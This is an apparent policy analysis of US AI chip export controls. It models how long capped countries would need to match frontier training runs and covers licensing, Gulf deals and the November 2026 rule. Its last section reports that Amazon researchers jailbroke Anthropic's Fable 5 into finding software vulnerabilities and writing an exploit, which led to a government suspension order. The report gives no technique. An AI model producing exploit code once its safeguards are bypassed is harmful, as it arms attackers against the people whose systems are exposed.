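Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any model for which it has published an estimate. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. At 1.97 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, the default allocation would have needed about 25 million seconds, or roughly 290 days, to match that training run. A government that obtained the doubled allocation could have matched it in about 147 days.

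These runs are long but plausible. The same chips would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the rule's control on model weights, in 59 days. CSIS says the rule aimed to keep middle-tier countries at least a generation behind that threshold. The default allocation alone could not have done this if one company held most of the chips. Epoch AI dates the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP to February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3. A country that had filled its allocation by then would have matched the leaders, at least in the size of a single training run.

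With permission from BIS, a validated national company could have had up to about 320,000 H100s in 2027. On the same assumptions, those chips could have performed about 9.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days and matched Grok 4's training compute in 46 days.

### A fixed cap and a growing frontier

Those comparisons use a model from 2025, while the allocation ran to the end of 2027. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued for two years after Grok 4, a leading run in mid-2027 would take 25 times as much:

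5 × 10²⁶ × 5² = 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP

It would take about 20 years with the default allocation and about three for the validated company. Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence interval for the yearly growth is fourfold to sixfold, which puts the time for the default allocation between 13 and 29 years.

These figures are extrapolations. No comparable estimate exists for the closed models of 2026, so nobody outside the companies can check whether the trend has held. The figure of 1.25 × 10²⁸ may be too high, because finishing such a run in 90 days would take about 4 million H100s under the assumptions above. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knew of in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the equivalent of 1.5 million, and Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by January 2028. The fivefold trend is starting to outpace data-centre construction, though a developer could train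 for longer or link several sites.

Growth in training compute may slow for other reasons. Epoch AI calculates that longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018. Developers can't keep lengthening runs indefinitely. The leading laboratories have also increased their compute faster than the world's supply of chips has grown, by taking a larger share of that supply. Once their share is large, Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more on how many chips the industry makes.

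*Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the memory and speed of successive Nvidia chips to estimate 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026 and 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for those of 2028. Nesov has no inside information and his figures are guesses, but they are a useful check because he used a different method. His 2026 figure is about half of what the fivefold trend implies. The midpoint of his two estimates on a logarithmic scale is about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for 2027, which the default allocation would have needed eight years to perform.

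A country with the default allocation would have fallen behind even if frontier training compute had grown much more slowly. At 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which Epoch AI finds the computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing, the country would still have needed five years to complete the mid-2027 run. It could have finished within one year only if frontier training compute had grown by no more than about a quarter since Grok 4.

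CSIS also argues that the caps shrink as chips improve. It calculates that 50,000 H100s become about 22,000 of the newer B200s, or 13,200 GB300s, and halves the last number for 2027 hardware. But the cap was on total computing power, not the number of chips, and a country with 22,000 B200s can do about as much training as one with 50,000 H100s. The allocation would have shrunk only relative to everyone else's clusters. The GB300 is a partial exception. CSIS's figures imply a TPP of nearly 60,000 per chip, which reflects its very fast 4-bit arithmetic, so an allocation filled with GB300s would be less useful for training with 16-bit numbers.

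BIS said in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that it wanted to reduce the risks of uncontrolled spread of the most advanced models and largest clusters "at any given time". Which models and clusters those are changes as the technology advances. The scheduled limits for validated companies rose to keep up, but the national allocation stayed the same for three years.

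### Changing the assumptions

The 40 per cent figure, the 16-bit numbers and the single owner are all modelling choices. The table shows the effect of changing each one separately, along with the limits for other buyers.

| Case | FLOP in 90 days | Time for a run of Grok 4's size |
|---|---|---|
| Default allocation, as above | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 293 days |
| Chips average 30 per cent of peak | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 391 days |
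| Chips average 50 per cent of peak | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 235 days |
| All training in 8-bit numbers | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 147 days |
| Doubled allocation | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 147 days |
| Five equal owners, each training alone | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 4 years |
| One buyer with 1,700 H100s, the yearly limit for small orders | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | 24 years |
| Validated company in 2027 | 9.8 × 10²⁶ | 46 days |

Utilisation matters least. Even an impressive improvement, from 30 to 50 per cent, yields less than a factor of two, and the frontier doubles in about five months at the fivefold annual rate.

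The gain from 8-bit numbers is smaller in practice than in the table, because some steps need more precision to keep training stable. It also gives a capped country little advantage over the leaders, who can do the same. If a country had the doubled allocation, trained entirely in 8-bit numbers and averaged 50 per cent of peak, it could do five times as much computation as in the base case. The training run extrapolated for mid-2027 would then take it four years instead of 20.

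Ownership matters much more. If five companies had won equal shares in what Hughes Hubbard & Reed called a race for the national quota, none could have matched Grok 4 in less than four years. A government could have avoided this by backing a single buyer or persuading the owners to pool their chips. There are methods for training one model across several distant clusters, and Barnett (2025) thinks better methods could seriously weaken rules that aim to limit training above a certain scale (*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*).

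A country could also have stretched its allocation by using Nvidia's H20 chips to serve its users and keeping its H100s for training. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) points out that chips below the control threshold, including the H20, did not count against the cap. The H20 is poor for large training runs but decent for running finished models.

### A laboratory needs more than one run

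The calculations so far assume that every chip is used for one training run for months, but no frontier developer works that way. Before a large run, researchers train many smaller models to find out which methods and mixtures of data work. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, called such experiments essential before a company commits its compute to a long run. After the main run, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Each attempt requires running the model, so this can also use a lot of compute. Once the model is released, developers need the same chips to serve customers.

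OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch also estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, so final runs may get less than a quarter of the total. The default allocation could perform about 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. A quarter of that is about 1.6 × 10²⁶, so a laboratory that divided its compute as OpenAI did would have needed more than three years to accumulate enough for one training run the size of Grok 4's. The validated company in 2027 would have had about 10²⁷ FLOP a year for final runs, enough for two runs of that size.

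A national laboratory could use less computing power, because it wouldn't have around a billion users to serve and could skip some experiments by copying published methods. But its staff would also learn to train a frontier model by running those experiments, and a laboratory that attempts one large training run without them risks wasting most of a year.

The fleets of the leading companies are therefore a fairer comparison than any single run. Epoch AI estimates them in H100 equivalents, with wide margins of error:

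| Developer | Chips used at the end of 2025 | Default allocation as a share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 3 per cent |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 3 per cent |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 4 per cent |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 5 per cent |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 8 per cent |

OpenAI used about 103,000 at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. The default allocation was half OpenAI's 2023 figure. The validated company's ceiling for 2027 was below OpenAI's 2024 figure, which would have put the company about three years behind. BIS had meant the schedule to trail the largest clusters by about 12 months, but the industry grew faster than the schedule did.

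A laboratory in a capped country could also have run fewer experiments at once than one in the United States. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, an older chip with roughly a third of the H100's speed, so the default allocation was equal to about six such clusters. Lee calculates that by December 2025 a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do about 70 runs of GPT-4's size in the time the original took.

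### Better algorithms

A model's quality depends on more than compute. Grok 4 used more compute than any other model with a published estimate, but Transformer notes that assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements. A country with the default allocation and excellent researchers might therefore have reached the 2025 frontier with a much smaller run than Grok 4's.

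The main objection to the arithmetic is that if algorithms keep improving, a cap that looks crippling today may not be in a few years. The usual estimate, which Barnett takes from a 2024 paper, is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a halving time of eight months, which is nearly the same, a factor of 2.8 a year. Both figures are averages from before developers spent heavily on reinforcement learning, so they may be out of date.

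Chip limits could still work indirectly if researchers needed huge clusters to discover the improvements. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tested this in July 2025. He listed 36 innovations that Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek had used in pretraining, the main phase of training, for two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the FLOP used to train every model in the paper that introduced it and recorded the combined speed of the researchers' chips. He then asked how many of the 36 a researcher could still have developed under caps of various sizes.

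A cap as tight as eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations, and so would a cap on total operations equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. The inventors of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of today's language models, trained everything in their paper on one machine with eight chips. That training took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which the default allocation could perform in two seconds. Nine of the innovations needed almost no training because they were faster ways to compute the same result, although testing some of them required many chips at once.

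Barnett, who would prefer slower algorithmic progress, concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow it dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival states. The total operations needed to develop an innovation are growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues to 2028, the median innovation will need 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. But even a buyer with 1,700 H100s, who would not have needed a licence under the Diffusion Rule, could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 17 days.

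The study counts published experiments but leaves out failures, which may have used far more compute. It often misses later tests of whether a method still helps in much larger models. It also excludes any discoveries that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have kept secret. However, researchers with fewer chips would probably have designed experiments that needed less compute. DeepSeek, which worked under US chip controls, developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett traced in its model, though he warns that companies tend to cite their own work.

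A middle-tier country could have done good research on algorithms under the caps. This might not have brought it to the frontier, because the leaders can use better algorithms too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that rising efficiency lets more actors reach a given level of performance, but also gives every actor more performance from the compute it already has. The developer with the largest cluster can therefore stay ahead while everyone else improves.

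### Last year's frontier and this year's

The next table combines the two trends to show how much algorithmic progress would have helped. It gives the time a run would take if it began in mid-2027 with the algorithms available then. It assumes that the compute used in leading runs grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, and that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year.

| Frontier to match | Compute originally used | Compute needed in mid-2027 | Default allocation | Validated company |
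|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 33 days | 5 days |
| Mid-2026 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 8.3 × 10²⁶ | 16 months | 76 days |
| Mid-2027 | 1.25 × 10²⁸ | 1.25 × 10²⁸ | 20 years | 3 years |

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a determined state can always build a model as capable as last year's. This is true of a state that can keep adding chips, but under a fixed cap it stops being true fairly soon. A country with the default allocation could have trained a model as capable as the best from two years earlier in about a month, but matching the previous year's best would have taken well over a year. By mid-2028, on the same assumptions, matching the previous year's best would take nearly seven years. The validated company could have stayed about a year behind the leaders in 2027, provided BIS approved its training runs.

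Faster algorithmic progress would improve the first two rows of the table but not the third. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year instead of threefold, a country with the default allocation could match the mid-2026 frontier in 147 days. Matching the mid-2027 frontier would still take 20 years, because the leaders would be using the same algorithms. The country could beat 20 years only by finding a large improvement that the leaders didn't have. If the leaders kept their improvements secret, the country would do worse than the table shows.

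Nobody would actually start a 20-year run. When algorithms improve quickly, it is better to wait and begin later with a more efficient method. With threefold gains each year, a run that would take T years if it started now will finish after

d + T ÷ 3ᵈ years

if its owner waits d years first. The total is smallest when the remaining run lasts 1 ÷ ln 3 years, or about 11 months. For the mid-2027 frontier, that means waiting until the spring of 2030 and finishing in the spring of 2031. Epoch AI uses similar reasoning to estimate the longest training run that makes sense, but it also counts better chips and bigger budgets, which would not have helped a country that had already used up its allocation.

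A delay of nearly four years would matter little to a ministry that wanted a good model for translating documents or reading scans, but a country that feared another state's superintelligence would get its model several generations too late.

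## Licences, ownership terms and partnership deals since May 2025

After May 2025, partner countries no longer had a national cap on chips. Whether a seller needed a licence depended mostly on who would own the chips and where that owner had its headquarters.

BIS kept enforcing two licence requirements that predate the caps. One covers shipments to certain countries, which in October 2023 included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Egypt and Vietnam as well as China and Russia, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). BIS presumed in favour of approval unless the country was under a US arms embargo. The other requirement depends on where the buyer is based. A company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo needs a licence wherever it takes delivery. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms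 Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a law firm's note on BIS guidance, explains that this second requirement did not lapse with the caps.

A data centre in Warsaw needed US permission for its chips if it was Chinese-owned, but not if it was Polish-owned. Since May 2025, US law has set no ceiling on the chips that Polish, Israeli or Indian companies can import. An argument that US limits still keep those three countries from frontier training therefore needs another basis, such as the fear of new rules.

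### The Gulf agreements

The Gulf states did need licences, and they negotiated for them. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation. Reuters reported that a preliminary version would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to the Emirati technology company G42, and the rest to American companies with data centres in the country. The Commerce Department announced that American companies would operate the data centres.

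These numbers come from press reports. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the regulation that added the framework to US export law in July 2026, contains no annual number and no percentage for G42.

If the report was right, G42's share was still large. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyers' guide to the November 2026 rule, puts Nvidia's B200 at 36,000 TPP, or about 2.3 H100s. With chips of that class, G42 would get the equivalent of about 227,000 H100s a year and the American companies about 910,000. One year's delivery to G42 would be more than four times the default allocation that the Diffusion Rule gave a country for three years. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, those chips could perform about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, more than Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4.

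The first approvals were smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for G42 and the same number for Humain, an AI company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up. A GB300 is roughly as fast as a B200 at 16-bit arithmetic, so each company could have the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s. A company that used all its chips for one training run could match Grok 4's training compute in six months.

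Neither the November 2025 authorisation nor the July 2026 regulation shows how many chips had been delivered to the Gulf. The regulation also makes the total harder to track, because BIS no longer issues a licence stating the quantity for each order from an approved buyer.

### A company that has to become American

The July 2026 regulation moved the UAE into A:5, the BIS country group that gets the most favourable treatment. BIS has to approve the recipient of advanced chips by name, according to *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, a note by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Some newspapers had wrongly concluded that the country could now import these chips without a licence.

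BIS approved eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) and their subsidiaries, with no end date. It also approved G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, but only until 6 April 2027. If the two "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply again to keep their status. BIS did not define what becoming a US company would require. If they moved their headquarters to Texas but kept the same Emirati shareholders, Abu Dhabi would still have a good deal of influence over the chips, whereas a sale to American investors would leave it with hardly any.

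Other Emirati companies can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS did not put MGX, an Emirati investment company, on the list, but promised to look favourably on licence applications for it.

All Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, can receive advanced chips without a US licence, in any quantity and with no expiry date. On paper, a ministry could order a frontier cluster without US approval. This is evidence against the critics' account, since it is hard to see why a government determined to deny partners their own frontier systems would write such a clause.

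However, the clause excludes state-owned companies, government contractors and organisations that depend on government grants, and every end user of the chips must have approval. A ministry could own the cluster but would have to employ the researchers itself. It is unclear from the text whether the state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi that trains the Falcon models counts as an agency or a grantee. According to the Federal Register, BIS could issue the regulation without public notice, comment or a waiting period. It could withdraw the privileges just as quickly.

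Saudi Arabia gained nothing from the July regulation. Assuming BIS still has it in the same country group as in 2023, Humain's suppliers still need a licence for every order, with a presumption of approval.

### Export packages and Pax Silica

The Trump administration also offered partners two schemes that seem to avoid the need for licences. President Trump created the first, the American AI Exports Program, by executive order in July 2025. Groups of American companies propose packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications for a foreign market. The Commerce Department selects packages, and federal lenders can help finance them. A foreign buyer signs a commercial contract and receives a working system.

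The order requires the packages to comply with US export controls, so buyers still need any licence those controls require. Buying a package also doesn't give a country the right to train a frontier model, although a contract could include enough chips to do so. The programme suits a country that wants AI in its hospitals and tax offices, with a single supplier responsible for it.

Pax Silica is a US-led pact on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Its first members signed a declaration in December 2025, promising to cooperate on these supply chains and to keep sensitive technology away from countries of concern. The European Union joined in June 2026. The declaration is a political commitment and does not allocate chips or waive licence requirements.

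Singapore was among the first signatories, but eleven months later BIS put it on a list of five countries with a raised risk of smuggling and began to require licences for chips shipped there. Membership may still have helped Singapore get US officials to listen.

The administration considered returning to a worldwide licence requirement. Press reports in March 2026 described a draft with stricter conditions for larger clusters, ranging from a light review for small orders to agreements between governments for the largest. This appears to have been the rule that BIS withdrew from White House review on 13 March. If it had taken effect, a Polish company would again have needed US permission for a large training cluster. The administration instead worked on a narrower problem for another eight months.

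### Chinese tenants in other countries' data centres

Companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the best American chips, but they could apparently rent them. Data centres in Southeast Asia bought the chips and sold computing time on them. According to the National Law Review guide, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips.

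The November 2026 rule targets this trade by restricting the supply of hardware. A seller needs a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, companies from Macau or the embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. That is roughly 760 H100s, which at 40 per cent of peak could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, less than a two-hundredth of Grok 4's training compute. BIS reviews applications case by case.

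A seller must collect evidence of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the centre can't or won't supply it, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use. BIS also adds up data centres that share workloads, so operators can't avoid the rule by splitting a Chinese customer's work between sites. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the rule covers a customer from a third country that trains or supplies models for a Chinese company, so operators must also check who their customers are working for. The exemption for American-owned recipients in the five listed countries doesn't apply here, so an American cloud company's site in Frankfurt has to meet the same conditions as a German one.

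The provision on chips already in place is probably the most important one for allied governments. A data centre in Poland may have bought its chips outright years ago, without a licence. If it starts renting more than the threshold to a Chinese company, BIS treats the new use as a transfer within Poland that needs a US licence. Operators that already served such customers when the rule appeared have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one.

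WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal power for all of this. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the user. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. In its announcement, BIS described the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about issuing the rule.

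BIS added that part of the prohibition was not new. Since 2023 the regulations had required a licence for chips shipped "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now interprets this to cover shipments to a foreign data centre where such a company uses more than half the computing power. It invites companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. A foreign operator that relied on the older advice may have been in violation for three years.

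The rule is aimed at Chinese tenants and doesn't limit what a Polish company trains for itself. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises that projects in Europe may continue to buy and run American hardware for ordinary customers. But if courts accept BIS's reading, the United States can regulate what people do with chips it allowed to be exported long ago. A later administration could use the same method to require a licence for large training runs. The November rule shows no plan to do this, but a country that considers its installed chips secure should allow for that possibility.

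### Five countries where the owner's nationality decides

The rule's other main part requires sellers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer intends to do with them. Sellers don't need one if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, as long as someone reports the shipment to BIS.

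Suppose a Brazilian company and a subsidiary of an American cloud provider, both in São Paulo, each order 1,000 B200s. The subsidiary's supplier can ship at once, and it reports the parties, items, quantity and destination to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The Brazilian company's supplier has to apply for a licence and wait. BIS considers the effect on US security and foreign policy, how well Brazil's export controls work and how closely Brazil cooperates with BIS on enforcement. The company has no control over the last two, so its order depends partly on its government's relations with the United States.

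The Diffusion Rule would have treated the Brazilian company better on an order of this size, 36 million TPP. BIS would have presumed approval as long as the order fit within Brazil's remaining allocation. Brazil now has no cap, but its companies have no presumption of approval and no allowance for small orders. A Brazilian university that wants one server with eight H100s needs a licence unless one of the few remaining exceptions applies.

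The Brazilian company can still rent chips from its American neighbour, and in one respect it is freer to use them than it would have been under the caps, because BIS abolished the restriction on training closed models above 10²⁶ operations for middle-tier customers, along with the control on model weights. A well-funded Brazilian laboratory could therefore train a very large model on rented chips in São Paulo and keep the weights. But it would need an American provider with a large cluster to spare, and the provider could refuse, charge more or favour a bigger customer. That makes renting risky for a laboratory that has to train a new model every year.

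Tribuna do Paraná's *EUA impõem restrições à venda de chips avançados para o Brasil* quotes the economist Igor Lucena, who expects a Brazil without advanced chips to be limited to AI of low and medium complexity. That would be right if BIS refused most applications and the American providers had no spare capacity, but the text of the rule alone does not support a prediction that strong. When he spoke, BIS had published no decisions for the five countries because the licences did not yet exist.

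The table shows what a supplier would need in order to ship B200s to various buyers at the end of November 2026, assuming the buyers have no Chinese tenants above the threshold.

| Buyer | Licence needed? | How BIS reviews the application |
|---|---|---|
| Polish company in Poland | No | |
| Brazilian company in Brazil | Yes | Case by case |
| American company's subsidiary in Brazil | No, but monthly reports | |
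| G42 in the UAE | No, until 6 April 2027 | |
| Emirati company not on the approved list | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| Emirati government agency | No | |
| Saudi company in Saudi Arabia | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| Chinese-owned company in any country outside the United States | Yes | Presumption of denial |

Oddly, an unlisted Emirati company therefore has better prospects than a Singaporean one. The Secretary of Commerce can also add to the five countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, so Poland's place in the table isn't guaranteed.

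The November rule also makes it harder for a country to avoid these restrictions by designing its own chips. Factories such as TSMC's must presume that a sufficiently advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip, and they need a licence to deliver it unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer counts as "authorized". According to Holland & Knight, only companies from Taiwan and certain country groups can be authorised, which excludes Israeli companies. An Israeli company can buy as many Nvidia chips as it likes, but it may need US approval before a Taiwanese factory can deliver chips the company has designed.

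### How the governments answered

According to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the day after the announcement that Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls but could facilitate American checks on companies there. He was fairly relaxed about chips that sellers book through Singapore and ship elsewhere, but worried more about those that local companies and data centres use. Nvidia attributed 22 per cent of its revenue to Singapore, which uses about 1 per cent of the chips. On the same day, Wong's digital minister met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and they agreed to work on arrangements for "continued trusted access".

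Malaysia has more to lose. IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation* puts data-centre investment in the country since 2021 at 385.7 billion ringgit (about £71.5 billion) and reports that shares in two Malaysian companies exposed to the industry fell by nearly 20 per cent on 17 November. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, nevertheless told operators to comply. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* quotes him as saying, "Whoever is willing to comply, comply, then you can buy the chip." He planned to pass the requirements to all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had explained them. He said he had seen no documents proving that tenants had re-exported chips.

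Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips* reported on the day of the announcement that the rule had caused no great concern inside Brazil's government, which had not ruled out negotiating or contesting it. Officials thought that American control over the supply gave Washington a strong bargaining position. By 19 November there was a task force to measure the effects, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026). ABES, an association of about 2,000 Brazilian software and technology companies, complained that the exemption could put its members at a disadvantage against American subsidiaries.

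That complaint is hard to answer on the rule's own terms. BIS chose the five countries because of the risk that chips would leak to China, and a subsidiary with an American parent is easier to punish. But a monthly report would reveal as much about a Brazilian buyer as about an American one. BIS could also have let trustworthy local companies qualify for reporting, as it let G42 qualify in the UAE. Juliana Antonelli, director of a Brazilian institute, accepts the security argument but still objects. She writes in *Entre Washington e Pequim* (2026) that Brazil may go on buying, but its freedom to decide on its own infrastructure now depends on a foreign power.

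The week after the rule came out, the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries. Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* says that authorities had investigated for more than two years whether the company diverted chips to China, and that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Malaysia promised to tell data centres not to host or serve the blacklisted companies. Its second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said in an interview on 25 November, "We will comply" (The Straits Times, *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). The rule may still change, since BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

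### What a host can do with chips it doesn't own

Because the terms favour American owners, many partner countries will host more chips than their own companies control. Under the reported Gulf agreement, the ratio was four to one. Amir described a similar situation in Malaysia, where the largest data-centre operators are mostly Western and mainly use the capacity themselves.

The host has jurisdiction, so its police can enter the building and its parliament can tax or regulate what happens inside. Malaysia and Singapore have both used such powers in ways that helped Washington. In July 2025 Malaysia began to require permits for high-performance American chips entering or leaving the country, Wong reported in *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*. An analyst quoted there thought the ministry wanted to avoid becoming a target of US export controls. Singapore's police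 and customs opened an investigation of several companies, including Megaspeed, in early 2025.

A host country could instead, for example, order an American operator to set aside a tenth of its chips for a national laboratory, but the November rule gives it a reason to hesitate. According to Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026), the United States may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, controls on other kinds of chips and a worse place in its export-control system. An order to reserve capacity would not obviously count as evasion, but a government that depends on case-by-case licences might still not want to take the risk.

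Malaysia benefits financially from data centres, but only to a limited extent. Data-centre and cloud projects made up 123.5 billion ringgit, more than a third, of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. Yet CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that a six-month disruption to data centres, combined with a delay to a quarter of the construction under way, would lower growth in 2027 by only 0.19 percentage points. Malaysia could therefore afford to lose some of this business, but American cloud companies could also build elsewhere, which weakens Malaysia's bargaining position.

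A stronger position requires more than hosting data centres, as the UAE shows. To justify the July regulation, BIS cited a military partnership, help in a recent American operation and more than a trillion dollars of Emirati investment in the United States. Data centres were a small part of its case. Malaysia and Thailand had attracted tens of billions of dollars in data-centre investment but still got a licence requirement. The comparison is imperfect because BIS also judged their smuggling risk to be higher, but it offers little support for the idea that hosting alone gives a country influence over the terms.

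In an emergency, the host government could seize the chips. A government that took over a campus with 100,000 B200s would have the computing power of about 227,000 H100s, but probably not the models, because the operator could erase the weights or withhold the keys to them. It would also need its own engineers to restart the cluster. In a country subject to licensing, the seizure would probably count as an unlicensed transfer because it would change who uses the chips, and American suppliers would have to stop sending parts.

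If the engineers succeeded, they could match Grok 4's training compute in a little over two months. The same chips would need more than four years to match the training run extrapolated for mid-2027, and they would have to last that long without replacements.

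## Access to finished models and its withdrawal

A country that can't train a frontier model can usually still buy access to one. The critics' second claim is that this access does not make up for a shortage of compute. Whether they are right depends on how dependable the access is and how much it helps a buyer build a rival system. Evidence on dependability came in June 2026, when allied users lost access to two of the best American models for nearly three weeks.

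### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, including small classifiers that block requests resembling cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the American and British governments both reviewed Fable 5 before its release.

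The order came three days later, at 5:21 on Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the same day that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, placing both models under export controls. Anthropic would need a licence before letting any foreign person use them.

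"Foreign person" also covered people inside the United States. Under the deemed-export rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the rule applies to employees who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. Anthropic's researchers on work visas therefore lost access to a model they may have helped train.

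The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A billing address shows where a customer pays from but not the user's nationality. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its older models running.

The government acted after learning of a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code that exploited one of them. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, said the method could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence,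 2026) reports a senior official's complaint that Anthropic's response had damaged the government's trust.

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in two weeks of testing, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could write the exploit, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, although Tech Policy Press mentions at least one security researcher who saw the underlying work and rejected the word "jailbreak". If the tests were sound, the order denied foreign attackers very little, because they could have used a Chinese model for the same task.

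### The legal basis

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a named company immediately and without public consultation. It had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require licences when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

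Mayer Brown finds some factual support for the second ground in the models' reported capabilities. But it knows of no precedent for using a rule about particular countries' spies to require a licence for every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons.

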